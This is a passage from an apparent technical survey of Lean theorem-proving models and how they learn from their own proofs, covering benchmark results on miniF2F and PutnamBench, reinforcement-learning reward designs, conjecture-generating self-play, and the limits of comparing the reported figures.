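*Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that the July model solved 84.0% of miniF2F with 32 attempts and 87.7% with 1,024. Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025), in *Kimina-Prover*, reached 92.2% by adding test-time reinforcement learning search, in which the model keeps learning while it works on the test problems. AlphaProof similarly trains on variations of a problem it is trying to solve. *Goedel-Prover-V2* lists the budget for Kimina-Prover's 92.2% as unknown, so that score can't be compared fairly with the 92.2% its own model reached with 8,192 ordinary attempts. A model trained at test time also has no pass@k in the usual sense, because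 its later attempts benefit from the earlier ones.

Numina's smaller models allow a clearer comparison of results before and after reinforcement learning. Numina first trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on data from its 72-billion-parameter prover, then applied reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts per problem, the 0.6-billion model's score on miniF2F rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, a gain of six problems, and the 1.7-billion model's rose from 73.0% to 76.2%, a gain of eight. (Elsewhere in its post, Numina gives 76.6% for the 1.7-billion model, a difference of one problem.) The 1.7-billion model could thus solve almost three quarters of the test after learning from a stronger prover's output, before it had trained on any proofs of its own.

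### How much came from the provers' own proofs

The table summarises what went into the main models of 2025. The miniF2F scores are for 32 attempts without corrections, and the last column gives the number of attempts in brackets.

| Prover | Starting model | Taken from other models or people | Training on its own proofs | miniF2F | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover (February) | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 base, 7 billion parameters | First round of proofs, from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Expert iteration | 57.6% | 7 (512) |
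| Kimina-Prover Preview (April) | Qwen2.5-72B | Human-written proofs; reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 10 (192), by a distilled 7-billion-parameter model |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April) | DeepSeek-V3 base, 671 billion parameters | Sketches and reasoning by DeepSeek-V3; open data sets | Expert iteration, including sub-goals; GRPO | 82.4% | 49 (1,024) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (August) | Qwen3-32B | Proofs and corrections from DeepSeek-Prover-V2; new problems by Qwen3-32B | Expert iteration on scaffolded problems; a variant of GRPO | 88.1% | 86 (184, with corrections) |

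No two rows in the table differ in only one respect. Goedel-Prover-V2 has a different starting model and better initial proofs than its predecessor, and it adds reasoning, self-correction, new problems and model averaging. Its paper has no score for the model after the first stage, when it had learned only from DeepSeek's proofs, and no run without the scaffolded problems. The smaller Goedel-Prover-V2, with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6% on miniF2F, higher than the 671-billion-parameter prover whose proofs it had learned from. This is impressive for its size, but it could be due to any of the later stages or to Qwen3, its starting model.

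The miniF2F test also changed. The first Goedel-Prover used an older version with some incorrect statements. The Kimina team corrected a number of them, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 both used the corrected set, to which DeepSeek made another small revision. Some of the rise in scores between February and April may therefore come from corrections that made problems provable.

The families are also not independent of each other. Goedel-Prover learned from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used Goedel-Prover's data, and Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Because one team's training loop started from proofs and problems produced by another's, the three families' success is weaker evidence for self-training than three independent successes would be.

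Only reinforcement learning allows a comparison of the same model before and after. These are the scores on miniF2F with 32 attempts:

| Model | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 48.2% | 50.0% | 1.8 |
| Goedel-Prover, first version | 57.5% | 60.5% | 3.0 |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 61.8% | 68.9% | 7.1 |
| Kimina-Prover-RL, 1.7 billion parameters | 73.0% | 76.2% | 3.3 |
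| Kimina-Prover-RL, 0.6 billion parameters | 68.9% | 71.3% | 2.5 |

The best score in these reports rose by 38 points between DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Goedel-Prover-V2. Gains of two to seven points from reinforcement learning cannot account for most of that rise. Expert iteration on the provers' own proofs must have contributed too, but the teams changed the base models, the borrowed proofs and the problem sets at the same time, and it is impossible to tell from their reports how much of the remaining gain came from each factor.

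## Developers' reports: AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and other provers that consult Lean as they work

Most provers in the previous section write a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. Other provers use Lean many times within one attempt, so its feedback can redirect that attempt as well as supply training data afterwards. The best known are Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which runs every tactic in Lean as it searches, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which builds its proofs from separately checked lemmas.

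### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. To give the prover enough problems to practise on, the company fine-tuned Gemini to translate about one million natural-language problems into Lean, with several versions of each. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the *Nature* paper, reports a total of 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem.

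The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the prover as a network with 3 billion parameters that predicts both the next tactic and the value of the current proof state. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the parameter count as 30 billion. The network trained on 300 billion tokens, then on 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics, and finally by reinforcement learning on the 80 million statements.

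According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, and every verified result goes back into training. A mistranslated statement can therefore still provide a training example, even if the mistake made it false. The main drawback of bad translations is that some of AlphaProof's practice is on trivial or odd statements.

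The search builds a tree of proof states. When a tactic creates several sub-goals, AlphaProof works first on the one that its value estimate rates as hardest, because the longest branch determines the depth of the whole proof. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a prover closely modelled on AlphaProof whose reward is minus the depth of the proof tree. A proof with 12 tactics in a row scores −12. If the first tactic instead splits the goal into branches of five and six tactics, the proof still has 12 tactics, but its depth is 7, so it scores −7. The reward therefore favours proofs that divide the work into short branches.

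### Training on variants of one problem

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while contestants have nine hours in total.

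AlphaProof kept training during the contest through test-time reinforcement learning. It generated variations of a problem it had not solved, tried to prove or disprove them, trained on the results, and continued until it found a full solution.

To see why it can help, suppose the prover has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. Then 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing a proof, and the prover gets almost no training signal from the theorem itself. But it may prove some of the variations, such as special cases, much more often. If training on those raises its chance on the original to one in a thousand, another 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a proof. In the terms of Chen and Li's theory, the prover moves towards the target through neighbouring theorems. The method fails if the variations the prover can prove have little to do with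 what makes the original difficult.

It is also very expensive. Kripner and Straka list 80,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning (a TPU is Google's AI chip), 100,000 for translating the problems, and 500 for each problem that gets its own training at test time. For the 244 test problems of miniF2F, that last stage would come to 122,000 TPU-days, more than the main reinforcement learning. With the same 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved 56.1% of PutnamBench, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5*. Like Kimina-Prover's score with test-time training, that figure is not comparable with a pass@k score. (The section on matched comparisons covers a later system, AlphaProof Nexus.)

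### Seed-Prover's lemmas

ByteDance's first Seed-Prover, from July 2025, writes whole proofs but revises them after Lean checks them. It states and proves separate lemmas, then derives the theorem from them. A proof of the sixth-power theorem from the section on sub-goals would then consist of three lemmas and a short final proof. If the proof of the third lemma fails, the first two lemmas are still valid, and the system can store them and use them in other attempts.

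*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and 0 otherwise, plus a penalty that encourages the model to write lemmas first. The developers removed problems the model solved in more than a quarter of its attempts. For problems that were too hard, they had the model generate easier variants and added those to the training set. Some prompts included a natural-language proof, lemmas the system had already proved, or a failed attempt with Lean's error messages, so the model practised using the kinds of information it would have at test time.

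At test time, Seed-Prover has three settings:

- In the light setting, the model revises each proof up to 8 to 16 times. It proved one problem from the 2022 IMO this way, at a cost equivalent to between 64 and 256 complete proofs. Without revisions it needed 8,192 attempts.
- The medium setting also runs a separate series of revisions for each difficult lemma. Some of the resulting proofs are more than 1,000 lines long.
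- The heavy setting starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function is injective. The system tries to prove or disprove each one, and over several days it collects several thousand proved facts. It then gives the few hundred most promising to the model as it works on the main theorem.

The developers found that lemmas with a low proof rate were often the crucial ones. This is plausible, since a lemma the model can prove on almost every attempt saves it little work.

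Seed-Prover's heavy setting and AlphaProof's test-time training both explore the mathematics around a single hard problem. AlphaProof stores what it learns in the model's parameters, while Seed-Prover stores it as a list of lemmas and leaves the model unchanged. (The next section describes an experiment that freezes the conjecturer, the model that invents practice problems, to test whether it has to keep learning.) Seed-Prover solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, one of them with a specialised geometry program.

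### Learning when to call Lean

For Seed-Prover 1.5, from December 2025, ByteDance started with the first version's model, fine-tuned it on synthetic examples of tool use, and then trained it by reinforcement learning as an agentic prover. It can submit lemmas to Lean one at a time, search Mathlib, and run Python programs. Each attempt can use up to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens.

Before reinforcement learning, the developers tested the fine-tuned model on every training problem. They dropped theorems it proved more than three times and theorems it could not prove with any kind of prompt. If it could prove a theorem only when the prompt included a summary of earlier failures, they kept the theorem but gave the model only the statement, so it had to learn to prove the theorem without the summary.

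A verified proof earned a reward of +1 and any other outcome −1. Replacing the first version's 0 with −1 should make little difference, because the training method, VAPO, learns from the gap between the reward and a value model's prediction of it. In simplified form, if the prover succeeds with probability q and the prediction is accurate, the predicted reward is 2q − 1. A success then has an advantage (the reward minus the prediction) of 2(1 − q) and a failure −2q. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages would be 1 − q and −q, so the change doubles both but keeps their ratio the same.

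Over more than 1,000 training steps, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average attempt fell from about 15 tool calls to 10 and from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The model was evidently finding proofs with less trial and error. The rise in accuracy alone does not show that it could prove new kinds of theorems, because the developers had selected problems that it could already prove in some way.

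The results on problems outside the training set are better evidence. Accuracy also rose on 200 PutnamBench problems, both with eight single attempts per problem and with more compute, when each attempt could run for up to eight rounds. When a round reached its limit on tool calls or text, the model summarised it and started the next one from the summary.

With that larger budget, the agentic prover alone solved 359 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, 57 of the 100 in FATE-H and 10 of the 100 in FATE-X. The first Seed-Prover's medium setting had solved 331, 35 and 9, using more compute. The developers tracked training progress using 200 of the 660 PutnamBench problems and chose the best-performing checkpoint, so the figure of 359 may be slightly inflated.

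The agentic prover also searched Mathlib less often at later checkpoints, even as its scores improved. The developers think it had memorised what the searches used to return. If so, part of the improvement came from knowing one version of Mathlib, because the developers had fixed the search tool to that version.

### The sketch model and the recursive workflow

The full Seed-Prover 1.5 system adds two models to the agentic prover. The first writes proofs in natural language. The second, called the sketch model, turns such a proof into a Lean sketch with separate lemmas. The sketch model also learns by reinforcement learning, but Lean supplies only part of its reward. The rule is

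R = +1 if N ≥ 3, F ≥ 0 and Q ≥ 0.7, and R = −1 otherwise.

N is the number of lemmas, F is Lean's score for the structure of the sketch, and Q is a quality score from language models. The natural-language prover first checks whether each lemma is true, and a single false one sets Q to −1. Another model then judges whether the sketch follows the original proof, how finely it divides the work, and whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. It also looks for mistakes caused by Lean's conventions, such as the one about subtraction. Four invented sketches illustrate the rule, assuming that Lean accepts the structure of each:

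| Number of lemmas | All lemmas judged true | Quality score Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | +1 |
| 4 | yes | 0.6 | −1 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | −1 |
| 5 | no | −1 | −1 |

The minimum of three lemmas stops the model from restating the theorem as its only lemma, but it also rules out good sketches with only two. A sketch can earn +1 before the prover has proved any of its lemmas, so the reward depends on the judgment of language models, which can be wrong in ways that a proof checker cannot.

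At test time, the three models work together as follows:

1. The natural-language model writes a proof of the theorem.
2. The sketch model turns it into a Lean sketch.
3. The agentic prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with up to three attempts of three rounds each.
4. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch.
5. If it can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, the system treats the lemma as a new theorem and returns to step 1.

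In the sixth-power example, if the sketch wrongly claimed that x⁵ = 5x + 4, the prover could disprove the claim and the sketch model would correct it. If the sketch correctly claimed that x⁵ = 5x + 3, but this was too hard to prove directly, the system would write a new proof and a new sketch for that claim alone. It can repeat this process up to four levels deep. If the theorem is still unproved, the system starts again with the lemmas it has proved so far.

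The full system solved 580 PutnamBench problems, or 87.9%, as well as 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X. Its budget for each problem was 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip. On PutnamBench, each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of solved problems, and some solutions took up to 53 hours. Given a larger budget, the system also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours.

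The full system solved 580 problems, 221 more than the agentic prover alone. It added a strong natural-language model, a trained sketch model and more compute, so the prover's reinforcement learning should not be credited with the whole total. *Seed-Prover 1.5* does not separate the effects of these additions.

### From InternLM2.5-StepProver to Aristotle

Other step-level provers also learned from their own proofs. InternLM2.5-StepProver, from 2024, applied expert iteration to a large set of Lean problems, using best-first search, which always extends the partial proof that looks most promising. BFS-Prover used the same kind of search without a value model, and its developers argued that this could outperform Monte Carlo tree search when the tactic model was strong enough. Unlike AlphaProof, both systems treat all the open goals of a partial proof as a single state, so they cannot work on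 the goals separately.

BFS-Prover V2 trained its tactic model with off-policy reinforcement learning, which can reuse attempts by earlier versions of a model. According to Kripner and Straka, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.1% on miniF2F by itself and 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the proofs. Adding this general-purpose model at test time raised the number of problems solved by about 22.

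Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, combines step-level search with natural-language planning. At the 2025 IMO it used a model with more than 200 billion parameters to propose tactics and estimate the value of each proof state. The model reasons in natural language before each move, which can consist of several tactics. If two sequences of moves lead to equivalent states, the search merges them to avoid exploring the same state twice. It can also try to prove the negation of any goal.

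*Aristotle* (2025) describes the training as a form of expert iteration. Harmonic trains the tactic predictions on the proofs that the search finds, except trivial ones. It trains the value estimates on proved states and on nearby states that the search disproved or could not prove after a lot of effort. GPT-f had gained most of its improvement from similar value estimates. Harmonic also turns intermediate goals into training theorems. If a proof passes through ten states in a row, the proof from each state onwards can serve as a separate example.

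For hard problems, Aristotle uses a language model to write an informal proof, divide it into lemmas and translate them into Lean. The search tries to prove the lemmas, and the language model revises the list based on which ones were proved. If the main theorem is still unproved, Aristotle can retrain on its attempts at the theorem and the lemmas. AlphaProof's test-time training uses variations of the problem, while Aristotle's uses lemmas meant to lead to a proof. The lemmas are more directly relevant than variations if the plan is sound, but training on them may be useless if it isn't.

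Aristotle solved five of the six IMO problems, one of them with a separate geometry solver. Harmonic reports that test-time training solved difficult problems that the original model had not solved with the same search budget. It also reports that the method helps with unfamiliar Lean definitions, because the model can learn how to use them from its first clumsy proofs. Aristotle also worked through several chapters of the Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, which uses its own definitions of integers and sets instead of Mathlib's. It found counterexamples to four exercises and proved all the others it was given. There was no matched set of exercises using Mathlib's definitions, so it is unclear whether the change of definitions made the work harder.

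### The trained provers of 2026

OProver, which the research group M-A-P released in May 2026, is trained to revise its failed proofs. In each round, the model receives the theorem, its latest failed proof, Lean's error messages and some verified proofs of similar theorems. It then writes a complete new proof. The prompt leaves out earlier failures, which keeps it short but means the model can repeat an old mistake.

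*OProver* (2026) describes a loop that uses these attempts in three ways. New verified proofs are added to the collection from which the model retrieves examples. Successful and intermediate revisions become fine-tuning data. Theorems that the model proves only some of the time are used for reinforcement learning. The collection has grown to 6.86 million verified proofs of 1.77 million statements, but the first proofs came from other open provers.

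The reinforcement learning scores every round separately and compares all rounds of all attempts at the same theorem. Suppose the model makes two attempts of three rounds each, and only the last round of the first attempt succeeds. The GRPO formula given earlier assigns that round an advantage of about +2.24 and each of the five failed rounds about −0.45. The two failed drafts that led to the proof get the same penalty as the three rounds of the failed attempt. In Seed-Prover 1.5, the reward depends only on how the whole attempt ends, so a failed lemma on the way to a proof gets no separate penalty.

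With 32 attempts, OProver's 32-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% on miniF2F, 33.2% on ProofNet and 11.3% on PutnamBench. It does well compared with other open whole-proof models. Its score on miniF2F's school-level competition problems is evidently a poor guide to its ability on harder ones.

Leanstral 1.5, which the French company Mistral AI released in July 2026, also revises proofs in response to Lean, but it can work for much longer. The model card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, gives its size as 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active for each token. Its training had three stages. The last, which used a reinforcement-learning method called CISPO, is the one in which the model learned from its own attempts. The technology site i-SCOOP describes two training environments, one where the model has to prove or disprove a theorem over several rounds with Lean's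 feedback and another where it works as a coding agent.

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports 587 of 672 PutnamBench problems solved, 87% on FATE-H and 34% on FATE-X. The PutnamBench result depends heavily on how long the model can work:

| Token budget per attempt | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

The same trained model thus solves 7% or 87% of the problems, depending on its budget. A comparison with OProver's 11.3% would reflect the length of the attempts as much as the two training methods.

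NanoProof, released in October 2026 by Kripner and Straka at Charles University in Prague, is a small reconstruction of AlphaProof's approach. Its one-billion-parameter model was trained first on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and then on its own proofs of about 97,000 translated problems. This last stage alternates between searching for proofs and updating the model. It gives less weight to theorems that the prover always or never proves, and to those it has proved with a single tactic, since no shorter proof is possible.

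A program also removes unnecessary steps before a proof enters the training data. In one run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) shrank from about 30 tactics to three.

After 45 hours of reinforcement learning on four accelerators, NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with 16 attempts at each. It cannot yet solve problems at the level of PutnamBench. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used 63,000 times as much compute in total, or 17,000 times as much counting only its main reinforcement learning. Their total for NanoProof leaves out the compute used to translate the practice problems, which they took from an existing data set. They ran the reinforcement learning three times and scored between 51.2% and 51.6% on the validation problems. Few of the larger projects report repeated runs.

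### What Lean's feedback changes during an attempt

The systems differ in how often they consult Lean and in what they do with the response:

| Prover | When Lean responds | What the response changes during the attempt | What learns from its own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | After each tactic | The search tree; the model too, in test-time training | The tactic and value network |
| BFS-Prover V2 | After each tactic | The choice of partial proof to extend | The tactic model, but not the Gemini planner |
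| Aristotle | After each move of one or more tactics | The search graph and the list of lemmas; the model too, in test-time training | The tactic and value model |
| NanoProof | After each tactic | The search tree | The tactic and value model |
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | After each complete proof | The next revision and the stored lemmas | The prover |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | When the model submits a lemma | The next step and the stored lemmas; the sketch too, in the full system | The agentic prover and the sketch model |
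| OProver | After each complete proof | The next revision | The prover and its collection of examples |
| Leanstral 1.5 | After each submission | The next revision | The prover |

Checking every tactic catches errors immediately and always gives the model the exact goal it has to prove. But it requires many calls to Lean, and it is hard to plan a proof one tactic at a time. Checking only complete proofs lets the model plan the whole proof but catches errors late. Checking each lemma is a compromise, and ByteDance argues that it is the most efficient choice. The 2025 IMO did not settle this, because Aristotle, which searches step by step, and the first Seed-Prover, which revises whole proofs, each solved five problems. Both relied on natural-language reasoning to divide the problems into lemmas.

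Outsiders cannot easily find out which parts of these loops matter. Google DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's training data or a version of the code that others can run. Harmonic's main account of Aristotle omits the size of the training set and the compute used for training. ByteDance gives the test-time budget of Seed-Prover 1.5 but not the model's size, the number of training problems or the compute used for training. M-A-P has released OProver's Lean data, and NanoProof comes with its data, code and weights, so other researchers can remove a component and retrain the model. NanoProof's developers, Kripner and Straka, had too little compute to do much of this themselves. They tested only one component in isolation, a rule that forces the model to propose more varied tactics, and it raised the validation score by two percentage points when the search was short.

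## Controlled experiments: what makes the loop improve and what makes it stall

The developers of the large provers changed many things at once, so their reports cannot show which change produced a gain. Several research groups have run smaller experiments that vary one part of the loop at a time. Most of these experiments test whether training lets a prover find new proofs or only makes it more likely to produce proofs it could already find, which is called distribution sharpening.

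### How to recognise sharpening

A rise in pass@1 can come entirely from theorems that the model could already prove with enough tries, so researchers also compare the original and trained models' pass@k at a large k. If the trained model proves theorems that the original could not prove with the same large number of samples, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the boundary of the model's ability as having moved.

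*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base and trained versions of reasoning models in general, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. It found that all of the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. On some problems, the base model could find a correct path but the trained model no longer could.

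A small calculation shows why large k is a demanding test. Suppose training raises the chance of a correct proof by a fifth, whatever that chance was before. The gains in percentage points are:

| Chance per attempt before training | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@32 | Gain in pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 1 in 512 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

To raise pass@512, training has to increase the probability of proofs the model finds about once in 512 attempts, rather than proofs it already finds often.

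A proof can be "already present" in a model to different degrees, however. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so whether a proof counts as new depends on how many samples are drawn. If training raises the chance of a proof from one in a million to one in a hundred, a strict reader could still call that sharpening, even though the model would almost never have produced the proof before.

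A better test for training loops is to give the untrained model as many attempts at the same theorems as the loop used, and count how many theorems each has proved at least once. Polu and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, and the three main experiments below all include one.

### GRPO and rare proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They trained it on 9,600 theorems, nearly all from Lean Workbook, that had been proved in an earlier search that used a lot of compute. The model made 32 attempts at each theorem in a single pass through the training set. They tested it on another 200 theorems of the same kind.

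GRPO clearly improved results for 1 to 16 attempts. The advantage shrank with more attempts, and near the maximum of 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

To find out why, the researchers took the correct proofs from the first 800 theorems and ranked each by its probability under the original model, relative to the other attempts at the same theorem. Then they checked whether its probability was higher under the trained model. The more probable a proof was originally, the more often training raised its probability. Training almost never raised the probability of the least probable correct proofs, which matter most for pass@512.

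He and colleagues call this rank bias. They suspect it comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the GRPO formula into changes to the model's parameters. The formula itself isn't the source, since it gives every correct proof of a theorem the same advantage. The bias also appeared in a toy problem where a small network chose among 128 actions, so it isn't specific to Lean.

Their correction, the unlikeliness reward, pays slightly less for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write:

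r = R · (1 − β · (G − rank)/G).

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, G is the number of attempts, and the rank is 0 for the most probable attempt in the group. He et al. set β to 0.25. Failed attempts still get a reward of 0. Suppose a group has four attempts, and only the most and the least probable succeed. Their rewards are 0.75 and 0.94, which give them advantages of +0.77 and +1.21, whereas plain GRPO would give each of them +1. Training skips groups in which every attempt succeeds, because the formula would otherwise give different rewards to proofs that Lean accepts equally.

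Taking two or three optimisation steps on each batch instead of one also helped. GRPO limits how far a proof's probability can move in one batch. Once the likely proofs reach that limit, the extra steps act on the unlikely ones. Each extra step added about 70 seconds to a batch that took 190 seconds.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved in its 32 attempts. Each theorem appeared only once during training, so the model had not trained on it before attempting it.

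| Version | Theorems proved | Gain over no training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 | – |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 | 153 |
| Two optimisation steps | 8,008 | 301 |
| Three optimisation steps | 8,006 | 299 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 | 316 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two steps | 8,065 | 358 |

The corrected versions also had a stronger penalty for departing from the original model. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline at large k but did not raise the results much above the original model's. The corrections slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2.

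In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the fully corrected method raised pass@32 on the 200 test theorems from 78.3% to 84.3% and pass@128 from 83.1% to 88.8%. The gain barely shrank with four times as many attempts, unlike the gain from standard GRPO. On miniF2F, the corrected method's gain was much smaller, from 47.1% to 48.8% with 32 attempts and from 49.2% to 50.6% with 128. The 200 test theorems closely resemble the training set, and Lean Workbook was probably already in the starting model's training data, since DeepSeek had trained the model on proofs of those problems.

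Standard GRPO does not always fail at large k. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the same starting model still added 2.7 percentage points on miniF2F with 25,600 attempts. The result of He and colleagues is better read as evidence of a common problem with a simple fix. Goedel-Prover-V2 uses model averaging to counter the same loss of variety after it occurs.

### When the pool runs dry

No choice of reward helps with theorems that the prover never proves. In one run reported in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), the prover had proved 11.4% of the Lean Workbook statements, translated into Isabelle. It then made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000 statements, and 131 were correct, about one in 19,000. Fine-tuning on 131 proofs has almost no effect, so expert iteration on a fixed pool of statements stalls once the prover has proved the easier ones.

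A conjecturer can add statements of suitable difficulty. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an early system of this kind that began with no human proofs. A randomly initialised model was given only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. A program restricted the model's choices at each token so that every conjecture was well formed. The model then searched for proofs, trained on what it found, and generated conjectures meant to be hard but provable. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures.

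At first the model proved only 10 to 20% of its conjectures, so Poesia and colleagues also trained it on statements proved during failed searches. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 must fail, but the model may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, which becomes a training example for both proving and conjecturing. Without these examples, the conjecturer went back to easy statements in all three domains and kept proposing them.

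With them, the conjectures became harder and the model got better at proving theorems people had chosen, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. But the conjectures mostly became harder by becoming longer. Early ones in group theory included e = e, where e is the identity element. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Its proof takes nine steps and contains no new idea. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a growing library, which meant the model had to prove everything directly from the axioms.

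### STP's conjecturer

STP applies the idea to a pretrained model. Its conjecturer receives a theorem, the prover's proof of it, and a lemma from that proof, then writes a related statement. For example, given the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the conjecturer produced (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every n ≥ 1, which is more general but can be proved with the same technique.

The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. The conjecturer then trains on those of its statements that pass several tests:

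- The prover succeeded at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, so between one and eight times.
- The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer was given.
- The shortest proof is not very short compared with the statement. The fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratio drops out, which removes many long statements with trivial proofs.

Dong and Ma then give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in the pool. If they rewarded each conjecture only on its own merits, the conjecturer could maximize its reward by repeatedly producing one successful kind of statement.

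The comparison between STP and expert iteration gave both the same number of attempts. Expert iteration made 64 attempts at each unproved statement, while STP made 32 and used the other half of its attempts on conjectures. STP still proved more Lean Workbook statements. In Isabelle, STP also outperformed expert iteration runs started from two checkpoints of an STP run. STP also beat the untrained model given the same number of attempts.

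STP's conjectures explain the difference. The prover proved at least 47% of them, while expert iteration got one correct proof in 19,000 attempts.

After 48 rounds, 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in Lean Workbook. Dong and Ma contrast this with an earlier best of 13.2%, but that figure comes from InternLM2.5-StepProver, a different kind of prover, so the comparison is not controlled. Many of the remaining statements may be impossible to prove. The researchers checked 20 of them by hand and found only seven provable, which suggests a maximum score of about 54%, though with such a small sample it could be anywhere from 39% to 69%.

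STP also did better than its starting model on test problems:

| Model | miniF2F, 128 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | ProofNet, 128 attempts | ProofNet, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before reinforcement learning) | 50.4% | 53.3% | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| After DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| STP, 24 rounds on Lean Workbook only | 57.2% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
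| STP, 48 rounds, with both validation sets added | 61.2% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 23.9% |

On miniF2F, the full version gained 10.8 percentage points with 128 attempts and 11.7 with 3,200. Sharpening would have made the gain shrink as attempts increased. On ProofNet, the gain was smaller and fell from 3.6 points to 2.9, a change too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated tests. The table doesn't include expert iteration, so it shows the effect of the whole training run rather than of the conjecturer alone. In a narrower test, leaving the conjectures and their proofs out of the final retraining lowered pass@128 by about 2 to 3 points on the two test sets.

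*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on certain topics even when the seed theorems vary, and that its constantly changing data make training unstable. Dong and Ma had to retrain the model periodically from its base on all earlier proofs to keep it from forgetting old skills. Onda and colleagues instead asked OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, for variations on the theorems in 40 Mathlib files. Of the 12,289 statements it wrote, 10,950 were well formed, but only 4,130 of those were new.

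### Self-guided self-play

STP's filters judge a conjecture mainly by how often the prover succeeds, and over a long run a conjecturer can learn to satisfy such a test with worthless statements. This is conjecturer collapse. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, designed a loop to prevent it and ran it for more than 200 rounds. (Luke Bailey is not the Bailey of the Kimina team, but both of STP's authors took part.)

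The team wanted to prove as many problems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323 hard ones. To build the set, it started with the statements that Goedel-Prover's developers had translated into Lean. It removed those that were easy for two older provers and those whose negation one of these provers could prove. It then drew 5,000 of the remaining statements at random and dropped the ones that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable.

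DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model supplied the starting point for three roles, a prover, a conjecturer and a guide. Each round runs as follows:

1. For every problem that the prover has not yet proved, the conjecturer writes one simpler statement that should help with it.
2. The prover makes eight attempts at each of the 3,323 problems and at each invented one.
3. The prover trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
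4. The guide rates each invented problem, and the conjecturer trains on a reward that combines this rating with the problem's difficulty.

The conjecturer's reward is the product

R = R_solve · R_guide.

If the prover solves a share s of its attempts at the invented problem, R_solve is 1 − s. It is 0 if no attempt succeeds, or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide gives marks for relevance to the target (0 to 5), for the complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and for redundant premises (0 or 1), and then

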